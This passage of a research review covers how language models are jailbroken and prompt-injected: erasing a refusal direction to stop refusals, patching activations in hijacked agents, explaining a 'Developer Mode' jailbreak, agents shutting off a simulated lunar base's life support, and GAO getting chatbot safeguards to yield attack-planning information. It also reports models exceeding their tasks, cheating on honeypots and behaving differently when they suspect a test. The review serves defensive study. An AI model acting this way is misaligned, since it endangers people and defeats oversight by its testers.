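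| Average of other runs in which the chatbot paid (same class) | Replacing an activation with an average alters the decision, whatever the average represents |

### The refusal direction

Much of this research builds on a result from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, r. They then erased that direction as the model ran:

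h′ = h − (r · h) r

Erasing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Some jailbreaks that append a string of apparently meaningless characters also suppressed it. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent something else, such as danger. They also warned that the result might not hold for proprietary models.

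Later work found more than one direction for refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as harmful content, missing information or abilities the model lacks. Each set gave a different direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both those it should refuse and harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal.

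Erasing directions was more selective. When the researchers erased the safety direction, models largely stopped refusing requests for safety reasons but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

Steering can therefore mislead someone who wants to explain a decision. If a researcher adds a refusal direction and the shop's chatbot stops paying, the chatbot can be pushed into refusing, but a weak refusal signal may not be why it had paid.

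### Patching a customer-service chatbot

Wen and colleagues used patching to study prompt injection. Their models played a support agent for a fictional company and were told to discuss only its products. The 300 test messages included blunt attacks, attacks presented within a plausible story, and ordinary questions. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and did most of the detailed work on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers.

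A probe could tell attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. But patching the last token of the prompt had little effect up to layer 18. The share of runs it reversed then rose sharply, peaking at about 92% at layer 24. Patching also worked best in late layers of the other models, between 63% and 91% of the way through. At each model's best layer, it reversed the decision in 77% to 92% of compliant runs.

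Some prompts led Qwen3-4B to comply on some runs and resist on others, which allowed a stricter test. Patching in the average layer 24 state from resistant runs raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%, and patching in a state from a resistant run with matching content raised it to 87%. The average from compliant runs left it almost unchanged at 54%, and a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%. The effect evidently depends on what the patched-in state contains.

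Another control makes the effect look smaller. For attacks wrapped in a story, replacing the state at layer 30 with the average from blunt attacks the model resisted flipped 96.5% of compliant runs. Random changes and the compliant average flipped none, but the average from ordinary questions flipped 42.1%. A state with no attack in it was often enough to flip a run, so only about 54 percentage points of the effect are specific to resistance.

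The results were much weaker in other settings:

| Setting | Flip rate | Random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts from an indirect-injection benchmark, sent as user messages | 70% | 13% |
| Hand-written orders to ignore the instructions | 66% | 32% |
| More varied attacks from two public collections | 12% | 1% |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text, 300 topics | 43% | 43% |
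| Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on | 21% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each token | 6% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B agents, instructions hidden in tool results | 28% | 31% |

(The first four rows also use Qwen3-4B. The patch was at layer 24 in the first three and at the last layer in the fourth.)

The random control matters here. In the first setting, the flip rate was still 61% at the last layer, but random changes there produced the same rate.

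Wen and colleagues attribute the failure with retrieved text to the donor, because an average over 300 topics mostly reflects the topics and carries little information about resisting. In a separate test with 44 successful indirect attacks, a donor from the direct attacks flipped 95.5% at layer 24, while that test's own donor flipped 16%. This supports their explanation, but the two sets of attacks differ, so it doesn't prove that a better donor would have worked in the larger test.

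The result for agents matters most for a shop, because its chatbot also works in several steps and uses tools. Patching a single token in these agents did no better than random noise at any layer, whether the researchers patched the end of the prompt or the point where the model committed to the attacker's action.

### Recognising an attack without resisting it

Dong and colleagues call it a "knowledge–action gap" when a model's activations reveal an injection but the model follows it anyway. The way developers train models may partly explain this gap. A model first learns to predict text, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Dong and colleagues tested two models that had not yet had this later training, and probes could already detect injections in them, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 on new kinds of material.

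Wen and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-4B. Attacks were perfectly distinguishable from ordinary questions at the first layer before and after the later training, but compliance fell from 65% to 28%. The later training apparently taught the model, though incompletely, to act on a distinction it already represented.

At the first layer, though, the probe may be detecting typical wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, rather than a representation of the attack itself. When Wen and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking digits, a first-layer detector caught only 13.3% of attacks, while one at layer 24 caught them all. They take this as evidence that layer 24 represents the decision to comply. But the detector only had to tell attacks from harmless messages, and a model can represent an attack clearly while resisting it. When Wen and colleagues probed agents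 for compliance instead, the best AUROCs were only 0.72 on one test suite and 0.54 on the other.

Jailbreaks raise a similar issue, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that the signals for recognising harm and for refusing are entangled in early layers and become independent in deep ones. They used this separation to build an attack that suppresses refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found less separation. The similarity between the harm and refusal directions was 76% to 97% of the maximum attainable, with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B at the low end. The degree of separation therefore seems to depend on the model.

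In the shop, a chatbot might therefore represent the claim of approval as suspicious and pay anyway. Making it better at detecting false claims would then help little unless detection also changed what the chatbot did.

### The role direction and the choice of tool

Yu and colleagues asked whether the signal for a command's role affects what a model does. Their probes had separated commands to carry out from commands to summarise with an AUROC of about 0.92. They defined the role direction as the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of command.

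For the patching test, they wrote 100 pairs of requests to Qwen-2.5-7B. One request in each pair needed a weather tool and the other a calculator, and the model had to reply with the tool's name. The researchers patched the last token before the reply in three ways. They replaced the whole activation, only the part along the role direction, or everything except that part. The table shows how often the model switched to the donor's tool:

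| Layer (of 28) | Whole activation | Along the role direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

A single direction out of thousands accounted for most of the effect on the choice in the late layers. Changing it in earlier layers had no effect, even where a probe could already detect the role.

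The result is odd, however, because both requests in each pair are genuine instructions. They should have nearly the same value along a direction that represents only role, so swapping that value should change very little. The direction probably also carries information about which action comes next. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to the direction and that the pairs differ in more than role. The test therefore can't show that a model obeys an injection because it mistakes data for an instruction.

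The next experiment used real attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment and paired runs that had the same task but ended differently. Copying the whole layer 20 activation from a hijacked run into a resistant one made 65.4% of the resistant runs obey the attacker, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% for three controls. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the attack success rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%. The late layers clearly matter here too, but a whole activation contains much more than role information.

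### Position, length and channel

Yu and colleagues also tried edits that need no donor. They computed the average difference in activations between hijacked and resistant runs, then pushed activations away from the hijacked side. The effect depended on where they made the edit. In 96 runs with Qwen, attacks succeeded 84% of the time without an edit, 31% with an edit just before the model's next action, and 28% with an edit to the injected text. Editing a random token left the rate at 83%. Results with Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

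The edit's effect could also fade over longer runs. With the edit at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 54% of all runs and in 84% of runs with three or more steps. The model can reread the injection at each step, which may restore the signal that the edit removed. Editing the whole tool result instead of one token lowered the overall success rate to 32%.

Directions also transferred poorly between channels, the researchers' term for the sources of outside text. In a new set of Slack attacks, a direction learned from Slack lowered the success rate from 34.6% to 21.2%. The role direction from the controlled prompts left it at 33.8%, no better than a random direction. A direction learned from simple tool results lowered the success rate of attacks through such results from 85.2% to 15.4%, but hardly affected attacks through Slack or the model's stored memory.

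The role direction looked decisive in the test with two tools but failed on realistic attacks, which seriously limits what that test can explain. A researcher who finds an edit that stops refunds when customers claim approval in the chat would still have to test it on claims in support tickets. On Llama, a fixed direction also failed to reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, which went from 26.3% to 27.4%.

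### Can models read roles or not?

With an AUROC of 0.92 for role, models appear to track roles well. This may seem to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found that models got roles badly wrong, since users' messages still registered mostly as user text inside tool tags.

The two experiments define role differently. Yu and colleagues used wording that truthfully stated each command's role, such as "Execute this request", so the model only had to understand the sentence. Ye and colleagues made the tag conflict with the style of the text.

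Both results fit a model that infers roles partly from cues an attacker can forge. In another test that fits this explanation, Yu and colleagues took 120 examples from three channels and removed the part of the activations that identified the channel. The AUROC for role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958, so the role signal seems to depend little on where the text came from.

A direct test would be to put "Execute this request" inside a tool result, where it has no authority. If the probe then classified the command as one to carry out, the signal that Yu and colleagues found could be forged in the same way.

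### Explaining a single jailbreak

Averages over many attacks can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a method for investigating why one particular jailbreak worked. It starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then searches for a small set of internal changes that would make the model refuse the jailbreak too.

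LOCA makes its changes along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of directions, each ideally standing for one concept. The search works like this:

1. Pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request, repeating or skipping tokens of the original if the lengths differ.
2. For every token and every concept, estimate how much a patch from the original would shift the model's first output token towards what it was for the original request.
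3. Apply the most promising patch.
4. Recalculate all the estimates, since the patch may have changed them, and repeat.

Trying every patch would take too long, so the second step uses an approximation:

change in KL ≈ (g · v) × [v · (h_o − h_j)]

KL is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities for the first output token. The activations h_o and h_j come from the original and the jailbreak, and v is the concept's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which KL changes as the jailbreak's activation moves. The first factor is the slope of KL along the concept's direction, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation in that direction. On Llama, the estimates agreed fairly well with the actual changes (correlation 0.81), though less well in the earliest layer tested.

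Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. LOCA needed about six changes on average to cause a refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, and about 9 to 12 in two Gemma models and a Qwen model. Two earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. LOCA did better mainly because it treats each token separately and recalculates after every change.

In one jailbreak, a request for help with an illegal purchase came with the claim that Llama was in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes at layer 11 were enough to make Llama refuse. The first strengthened a concept that is active after harmful requests, and the second weakened one that is active after requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had hidden the harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

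That explanation is plausible, but the same jailbreak was harder to explain at layer 3, where LOCA needed five changes. The last change caused a refusal by strengthening a concept associated with harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that concept. They also found that pairing the tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order, so it is risky to conclude much from which word of the original supplied a patch.

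Another weakness is how the method defines refusal. LOCA counts an answer as a refusal when its first token matches the first token of the model's answer to the original request, and many refusals begin with "I". One jailbroken answer opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. In 10% of the Llama cases, the answers to the original and the jailbreak began with the same word, so the method can't work properly on them. When the researchers had an automated judge read the full answers for 50 cases, LOCA still did better than the earlier methods.

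LOCA shows that a set of changes is sufficient to restore refusal. Other sets might also work, and the search doesn't guarantee that it has found the smallest. A useful next test would be to make the opposite changes to the model's activations on the original request. If the model then answered the request, that would be stronger evidence that the jailbreak had worked through those concepts.

A researcher could try the same approach on the refund. The original version would be the plain request for £180, which the chatbot declines, and the second would add the false claim of approval. If strengthening a concept related to spending limits made the chatbot decline again, the researcher would have a specific explanation to test, for instance by having the customer mention the £50 limit.

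### A point of leverage need not be where the model decides

A patch can change the outcome when applied at any point that the relevant information has to pass through, even if earlier layers produced that information.

Wen and colleagues tested this at layer 24. Each layer has two parts, an attention part that brings in information from other tokens and a second part that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the activation that arrives from the layer before. Replacing the whole activation flipped 90.5% of decisions, but replacing the output of either part alone flipped only 21.4%. The researchers conclude that most of the signal was already in the incoming activation, and they describe layer 24 as a point of leverage rather than the place where the model works out its decision. (They don't report replacing both outputs together, which would have been a stricter test.)

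Wen and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, which may explain why their early patches had little effect. In an early layer, the information that matters may still be at the tokens of the attack itself, and later layers can copy it to the last token after the patch. LOCA can patch any token, and it caused refusal in every Llama case by layer 7 of 32. In early layers it mostly patched tokens from the user's request, and in the middle layers it shifted towards the tokens just before the answer. The two studies used different attacks and models, but together they suggest that early layers can control the outcome if the researcher edits the right tokens.

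A decision can also form after the model has read the prompt. Jia and colleagues' reruns showed that with reasoning on, less of the outcome is settled when a model first reads an injection. This may be why the flip rate for Qwen3-4B peaked at only 21% with reasoning on. A patch at the end of the prompt comes before much of the text that shapes the decision, and later reasoning can undo its effect.

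A chatbot that reasons and uses tools may not make its decision in a single place. A researcher could patch activations at several tokens or steps at once, but this changes more information and makes it harder to tell which part mattered.

### From small open models to commercial ones

Outside researchers can patch activations only in open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial models, so they have to judge which findings are likely to carry over to the commercial models.

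Recognition of injections seems to be general across models. Dong and colleagues' probes did about as well on a model with 2 billion weights (an AUROC of 0.979) as on one with 2.8 trillion (0.977). But the signal was strongest at different depths, at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, so even a researcher with access to a new model's weights would have to search for it again.

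Size alone doesn't predict how vulnerable a model is either. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time on the Qwen-2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, 47.0% on the one with 7 billion and 42.5% on the one with 14 billion. They succeeded only 27.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, which is close in size to the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The rates follow no trend with size that could be extrapolated to a commercial model, and differences in training may matter more.

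The evidence about what controls the decision applies least to the products that companies now deploy. Patching activations had the clearest effects on models that answer at once, without reasoning or tools. The effects shrank or vanished in reasoning models and agents, which are closer to those products.

A small model can still help to monitor a large one. Dong and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B transcripts from other models and applied its probe to the resulting activations. The probe detected injections about as well as the probes built for those models. A deployer could use this method to monitor a commercial chatbot whose activations are hidden. But the probe would measure how Qwen processes the transcript, so it couldn't explain why the chatbot obeyed an injection.

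Findings from open models are more useful for making predictions that outsiders can test. Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion implied that forged reasoning should lose its power when rewritten in ordinary prose, and it did in both the open and commercial models they tested. Similarly, if patching an open model suggests that the model pays because the claim reads like an instruction from the shop, the shop's tester can reword the claim so that it is plainly the customer's own and see whether the commercial chatbot pays less often. Fewer payments would support the explanation, though the commercial model might produce the same behaviour through a different internal process.

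## Does the behaviour carry over to real use?

Suppose the shop's tester finds that the chatbot pays in 30% of attack runs, and the tester has a good explanation of why. The manager still wants to know what will happen when real customers make the same false claim. If the chatbot behaves differently in tests than in ordinary work, the real rate could be much higher or lower, and the explanation might not apply in the shop.

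### Two suspicions that bias results in opposite directions

A model shows simulation awareness when it treats its surroundings or tool results as simulated in its reasoning or answers. The shop's chatbot might infer from a database with a single order that no money will change hands, and pay for that reason. The test would then show more bad behaviour than would occur in real use.

Evaluation awareness means that the model recognises it is being tested. If the chatbot suspects a test of whether it respects the £50 limit, it may decline a refund that it would have paid to a real customer. The test would then understate the chatbot's bad behaviour in real use.

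A model can suspect that its environment is simulated without suspecting that it is being tested, and vice versa. An agent that knows it is working in a practice copy of a company's systems may not think that anyone is judging its conduct, and a tester can question a live product that contains nothing simulated. The kind of test the model suspects also matters, because a model that thinks its hacking skill is being tested has a reason to attack harder, while one that thinks it is in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves acceptably, has a reason to hold back.

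### What the models in the Mythos 5 investigation suspected

Järviniemi and colleagues searched for both suspicions in the reasoning traces from their 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other six models in less than 10%.

A milder suspicion, that internet services such as GitHub were simulated, was much more common. Most models considered this possibility in more than half of their runs. The suspicion is sensible, because real cybersecurity exercises often contain simulated parts. All the models except GPT-6 Astra stated that the services were real more often than they stated that the services were simulated, and many traces contained both statements. Mythos 5 concluded in one passage that a valid security certificate proved it had reached the real GitHub, and in another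 that the certificate and everything else were fake.

GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32% is hard to interpret because the model might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks went beyond the assigned task even in a simulated world. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model mentions a simulation, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use.

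Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulation when their actions have real effects. Mythos 5 called the developer it attacked in July a simulated character. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model's belief that a test is simulated makes the result less worrying only if the model can reliably recognise real situations.

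### Why later models' better scores are ambiguous

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs. When the investigators asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included testing alignment as at least part of the purpose. The question may have prompted the idea, so 45% probably overstates how often the model suspected this during the task. The 2% could be too low, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

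Anthropic's later models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5, but they also mentioned alignment evaluations much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because a greater ability to recognise this kind of test would produce the same scores.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has since become more common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Some tests arouse more suspicion than others, so the rise from 2% to 96% may not be due entirely to the model. Anthropic's audits show a smaller increase. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for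 Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

These figures don't measure how much the suspicion changes behaviour. A model could notice every test and still act exactly as it would otherwise, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. To measure the effect of suspicion, a tester has to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. One line added at the start told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

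On most of peralice's other honeypots, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. Its average cheating rate across the whole set was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that contained exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that outside the honeypots it lied and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. This pattern would be expected if part of the improvement applies only to tests the model can recognise. The evidence is thin, though, because the work took a couple of days and peralice tried the added line on only one environment. Peralice also chose that line because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be the most revealing.

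### A life-support system under attack

The most thorough attempt to make a staged attack realistic, and to check whether this worked, uses a simulated lunar base. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put language models in charge of the base's life support and told them to keep its four crew members alive. The simulator, based on NASA research, calculates how the air changes after each command.

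A run proceeds as follows:

1. The base operates for 24 simulated hours without the agent, so that the agent takes over a working system.
2. The agent works up to 24 shifts of four hours each. On every shift it must read a communications feed.
3. For six shifts the feed contains only true readings. From the seventh, each message also carries the next part of a fixed attack text.
4. The text argues over several shifts that keeping the crew alive is not this agent's job, for example because the whole mission is a rehearsal. In the main scenarios it names no equipment until its tenth part.
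5. The attacker can't alter any sensor or control. An agent that switches off life support sees the air get worse, and can switch it back on at any time.

Habdank ran 893 of these episodes on 11 models and kept 720 after removing those with technical faults. In 38 full-length episodes without an attack, no agent switched off life support. Under attack, 90 episodes included a shutdown, and 35 episodes ended with the whole crew dead. (Five of the 35 came from a variant of the attack that never asked for a shutdown.)

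### Who appears to send the message

The system prompt told the agent how to regard the extra text. It described the text as the agent's own commission, as a message from a peer, or as unverified text that was explicitly not an order, or it left the agent to judge. The attack text itself stayed identical. The table shows how many episodes included a shutdown:

| Model | Own commission | Peer | Agent must judge | Unverified |
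|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-6, three variants | 1 of 33 | Not run | 0 of 24 | Not run |

Claude Sonnet 5 never switched off life support in 13 episodes. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched it off in 5 of 10, but a configuration error makes its results for each sender unreliable.

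The counts combine two versions of the system prompt and several attack stories, and Habdank chose the stories that worked best against each family of models, so small differences between rows mean little. The differences within rows are much clearer. Grok 4.7 obeyed six times out of six when the text was presented as its own commission and zero times out of six when it came from a peer. Zero out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, but the difference between the two results is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

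The models seemed to respond more to authority than to consequences. Habdank ran a control attack of the same form that asked the agent only to skip a redundant check, which could harm nobody. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one. When the text came as its own commission, GPT-5.6 had life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes, but it skipped the check in only 5 of 17. The agent could test the harmless claim against its own system prompt but often had no way to disprove the lethal one, so this difference doesn't prove that the model values a procedure above human life.

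In 70 of the 90 episodes with a shutdown, the agent inferred from the argument that it should switch off equipment and did so before the attack messages had named any. A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands would have found nothing to block in those messages, so Habdank recommends also checking each action against the agent's standing duties just before the agent takes it.

The model families differed in what they did after a shutdown. GPT-5.6 turned the equipment back on at least once in 39 of its 48 episodes with a shutdown, often after readings showed that carbon dioxide had risen. Grok did so in one of its 36. Counting only shutdowns would have missed this difference. Deaths alone would also have been an incomplete measure, because many of the attacks that worked killed no one.

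### Repairing the flaws in the simulation

In early trials, agents worked out that the base was simulated, and their reports told Habdank how:

| What gave the simulation away | Repair |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero on the first shift | Run the base for 24 hours before the agent starts |
| Timestamps counted up from zero | Use ordinary calendar dates |
| Crew members had placeholder names | Use realistic ones |
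| Two readings in one shift had the same time | Move the clock forward with every tool call |
| Sensor names identified the simulator | Rename them after real equipment |
| The agent could open the test's own files | Restrict it to its workspace |

The last flaw changed an outcome when one agent found the attack in a file that labelled it as test material and refused to follow it.

After the repairs, agents stopped calling the base a simulation in their reports. Words such as "simulation" appeared in only three of 672 episodes, never before the attack and never as the agent's own claim. A tester who read only the reports would have concluded that the repairs had worked.

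Habdank found otherwise in the reasoning traces. Before any attack text arrived, Grok 4.7 used such a word in its trace in 54 of 72 episodes (75%), compared with 6 of 84 (7%) for Grok 4.6 under the same system prompt. In 52 of the 54, it did so on its first shift. The rates for GPT-6's three variants ranged from 3% to 34%. Grok 4.7 also wrote more than twice as much reasoning as Grok 4.6, partly because Habdank ran it on its highest reasoning setting, but length doesn't explain the gap. Grok 4.7 used the words about ten times as often per 10,000 characters.

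Grok 4.7's behaviour varied with the apparent sender, and calling the base a simulation did not make it safer. It called the base a simulation in five of its six episodes under the trusted commission, and all six ended with life support off. It also did so in five of the six episodes under the peer label, and none of those agents switched anything off.

This doesn't show whether the suspicion affects behaviour. Suspecting a simulation should if anything make an agent more willing to shut down life support, since nobody real would suffer, but Grok 4.7 already did so every time under the trusted label, so the rate couldn't rise. Almost every episode contained the remark, so there were too few without it to compare. The word count is also crude, because an agent can use "simulated" to describe a calculation about the air, or recognise the simulation without mentioning it. Habdank reports no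 comparison of shutdown rates before and after the repairs, and changed the attack texts over the same period, so the study can't show how much the flaws had affected behaviour.

The same gap applies to the study's best result, in which GPT-6 almost never obeyed the attack that had worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-6 may resist such attacks in general, it may be vulnerable to a different story that nobody has tried, or it may have recognised a test. GPT-5.6 returned no reasoning traces, so nobody can tell whether GPT-6 was more likely to suspect a test.

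### Tests of live products and real incidents

Covert tests of live products avoid many of these problems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators asked two of them about an attack with explosives and the other two about an attack on the electricity grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The requests set off safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got round these safeguards with common techniques. None of the information was new, but assembling it without the chatbots would have taken weeks or months.

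According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the report, the investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with little knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only when they improvised follow-up messages based on each chatbot's replies. They then consulted outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested places, though they could not verify every step.

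The prewritten prompts failed, which fits the evidence from simulations, where automated attackers often got past defences that had blocked every fixed attack. A shop that tests its chatbot only with a fixed script is likely to overestimate how well the chatbot will resist a persistent customer.

The GAO results also look very different depending on whether a tester counts single answers or whole conversations. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. Yet the investigators got what they wanted from the conversations.

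The tests are weak evidence about causes. GAO ran one test on each platform, without matched controls, and did not publish its techniques or identify which platform produced which result. Its investigators could see only what a customer sees, so they could not tell whether the chatbots believed their stories, missed the danger, or recognised it and answered anyway. The companies have also changed their products since the spring. The tests show that determined people could get past the safeguards of real products at that time, but finding out why still requires a simulation.

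UK AISI's work on Mythos 5 allows a rough comparison between a simulation and the real thing. Anthropic counts nine harmful runs out of 43 in the original test, or 21% (Wilson interval 11% to 35%). The rate of attempted attacks in the simulated challenges was 60%.

The two rates measure different things, and the simulated challenges began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, which may have pushed the model towards desperate methods. The 60% is therefore not a forecast of how often Mythos 5 would do this in real work. The shop should not treat its own 30% as a forecast either until it has checked the figure.

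### Checks for the shop's tester

The tester can begin by making the simulation more realistic. They run the attack, find every remark in the chatbot's traces and replies that treats the situation as artificial, fix whatever prompted it, and run the attack again. Suppose that 20 of the original 40 runs mention a test and 12 end in a refund. After the tester adds several hundred ordinary orders and replaces an obviously fake order number, two of 40 new runs mention a test and 20 end in a refund. (All figures for the shop are invented.) The rise in refunds from 30% to 50% suggests that the first version made the chatbot look safer than it is. With 40 runs of each version, a difference this large could still be chance, and the tester would need about 93 of each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

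The tester can also make the simulation less convincing, as peralice did, by adding a line to tell the chatbot that the conversation is a test. If the refund rate stays the same, the chatbot's behaviour probably doesn't depend much on whether it suspects a test. If the rate falls, the size of the drop shows how much suspicion can change the result. The tester also needs a matched control for the added line, such as a neutral sentence of the same length.

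The next check compares the simulation with the shop's records. The tester takes real conversations in which customers asked for large refunds, removes personal details, and counts how often the chatbot mentions a test or a simulation. This baseline is needed because some models make such remarks in real use too. If the chatbot mentions a test in 1% of real conversations and 30% of staged ones, something in the simulation is revealing that it is staged. The tester can also show a second model a mixture of real and staged transcripts and ask which are staged and why. If the second model does much better than chance, the tester can use its reasons to find what else to fix in the simulation.

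Real records may contain few attacks, and a quick search can miss them. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Those transcripts came from tests, training and internal work, but a shop could search its customer records in the same two stages, starting by flagging every refund above £50.

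Finally, the tester should report runs that mention a test separately. Here are the original 40 runs again:

| What the trace mentions before the decision | Runs | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| A possible test | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| No test | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All runs | 40 | 12 (30%) |

The overall rate of 30% describes neither group. A tester who distrusts the runs that mention a test can still use the other 20 to put limits on the rate. It would have been 25% (10 of 40) if none of the suspicious runs had ended in a refund, and 75% (30 of 40) if all of them had. That wide range is what the tester can fairly conclude from these runs about a chatbot that suspects nothing.

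The tester should count only remarks that come before the decision, since a chatbot may mention a test afterwards as an excuse. The tester should also count remarks about a simulation separately from remarks about a test, because the two are likely to bias the refund rate in opposite directions and could cancel out if combined. Even then, the split does not prove that suspicion prevented refunds. When the chatbot happens to reason more carefully, it may be more likely both to notice the test and to check the approvals log. The realism edits are better evidence of cause because the tester decides which runs get the more convincing version.

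The runs in which the chatbot doesn't mention a test will include some in which it recognised one without saying so. A researcher with the model's weights can look for these using a probe or the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. A shop that uses a commercial model can't do this, and if its provider supplies only summaries of the reasoning, the shop may also miss suspicions that the chatbot wrote down.

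## From an explained decision to a repair

Suppose the tester concludes that the shop's chatbot pays because it treats a customer's claim of approval as if the approval were on record. The shop can treat this explanation as a diagnosis if it passes three tests:

1. It predicts which new attacks will succeed, including kinds that the tester didn't use to form it.
2. Changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour, while a similar but irrelevant change doesn't.
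3. A repair aimed at the cause stops new attacks without blocking legitimate requests.

### Testing the explanation

To test the prediction, the tester writes 40 new messages and, before running any, sorts them into those that state an approval and those that only mention a supervisor or plead urgency. The first group should succeed more often. Sorting first matters because the tester could explain almost any pattern afterwards. Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion did well on a similar test, since their measurements predicted an attack's success before the model had written anything.

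The tester can change the supposed cause by adding a line to the order record stating that no supervisor has approved a refund. If the chatbot had been treating the approval as recorded, it should issue the refund less often. As a matched control, the tester can instead add a neutral line of the same length.

The repair must be tested separately. Here are invented results for three repairs, with 40 runs in each cell. In the new attacks, the attacker claims authority in other ways, such as by citing a message from head office.

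| Repair | Known attacks: improper refunds | New attacks: improper refunds | Genuine approvals: refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (30%) | 11 (28%) | 38 (95%) |
| Filter that blocks messages mentioning a supervisor | 0 | 10 (25%) | 0 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 3 (8%) | 7 (18%) | 30 (75%) |
| Permission check in the refund tool | 0 | 0 | 38 (95%) |

The filter catches every message it was based on, but it misses most new attacks and rejects every customer with a genuine approval. The warning helps with known attacks, but the drop from 11 to 7 on new ones could easily be due to chance, and the chatbot now refuses more honest customers. Only the permission check passes on known attacks, new attacks and honest customers.

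The check's success is weak evidence for the diagnosis, though, because it would stop improper refunds even if the chatbot paid out of sympathy or had misread the limit. The line in the order record would protect the shop less but provides better evidence about the cause.

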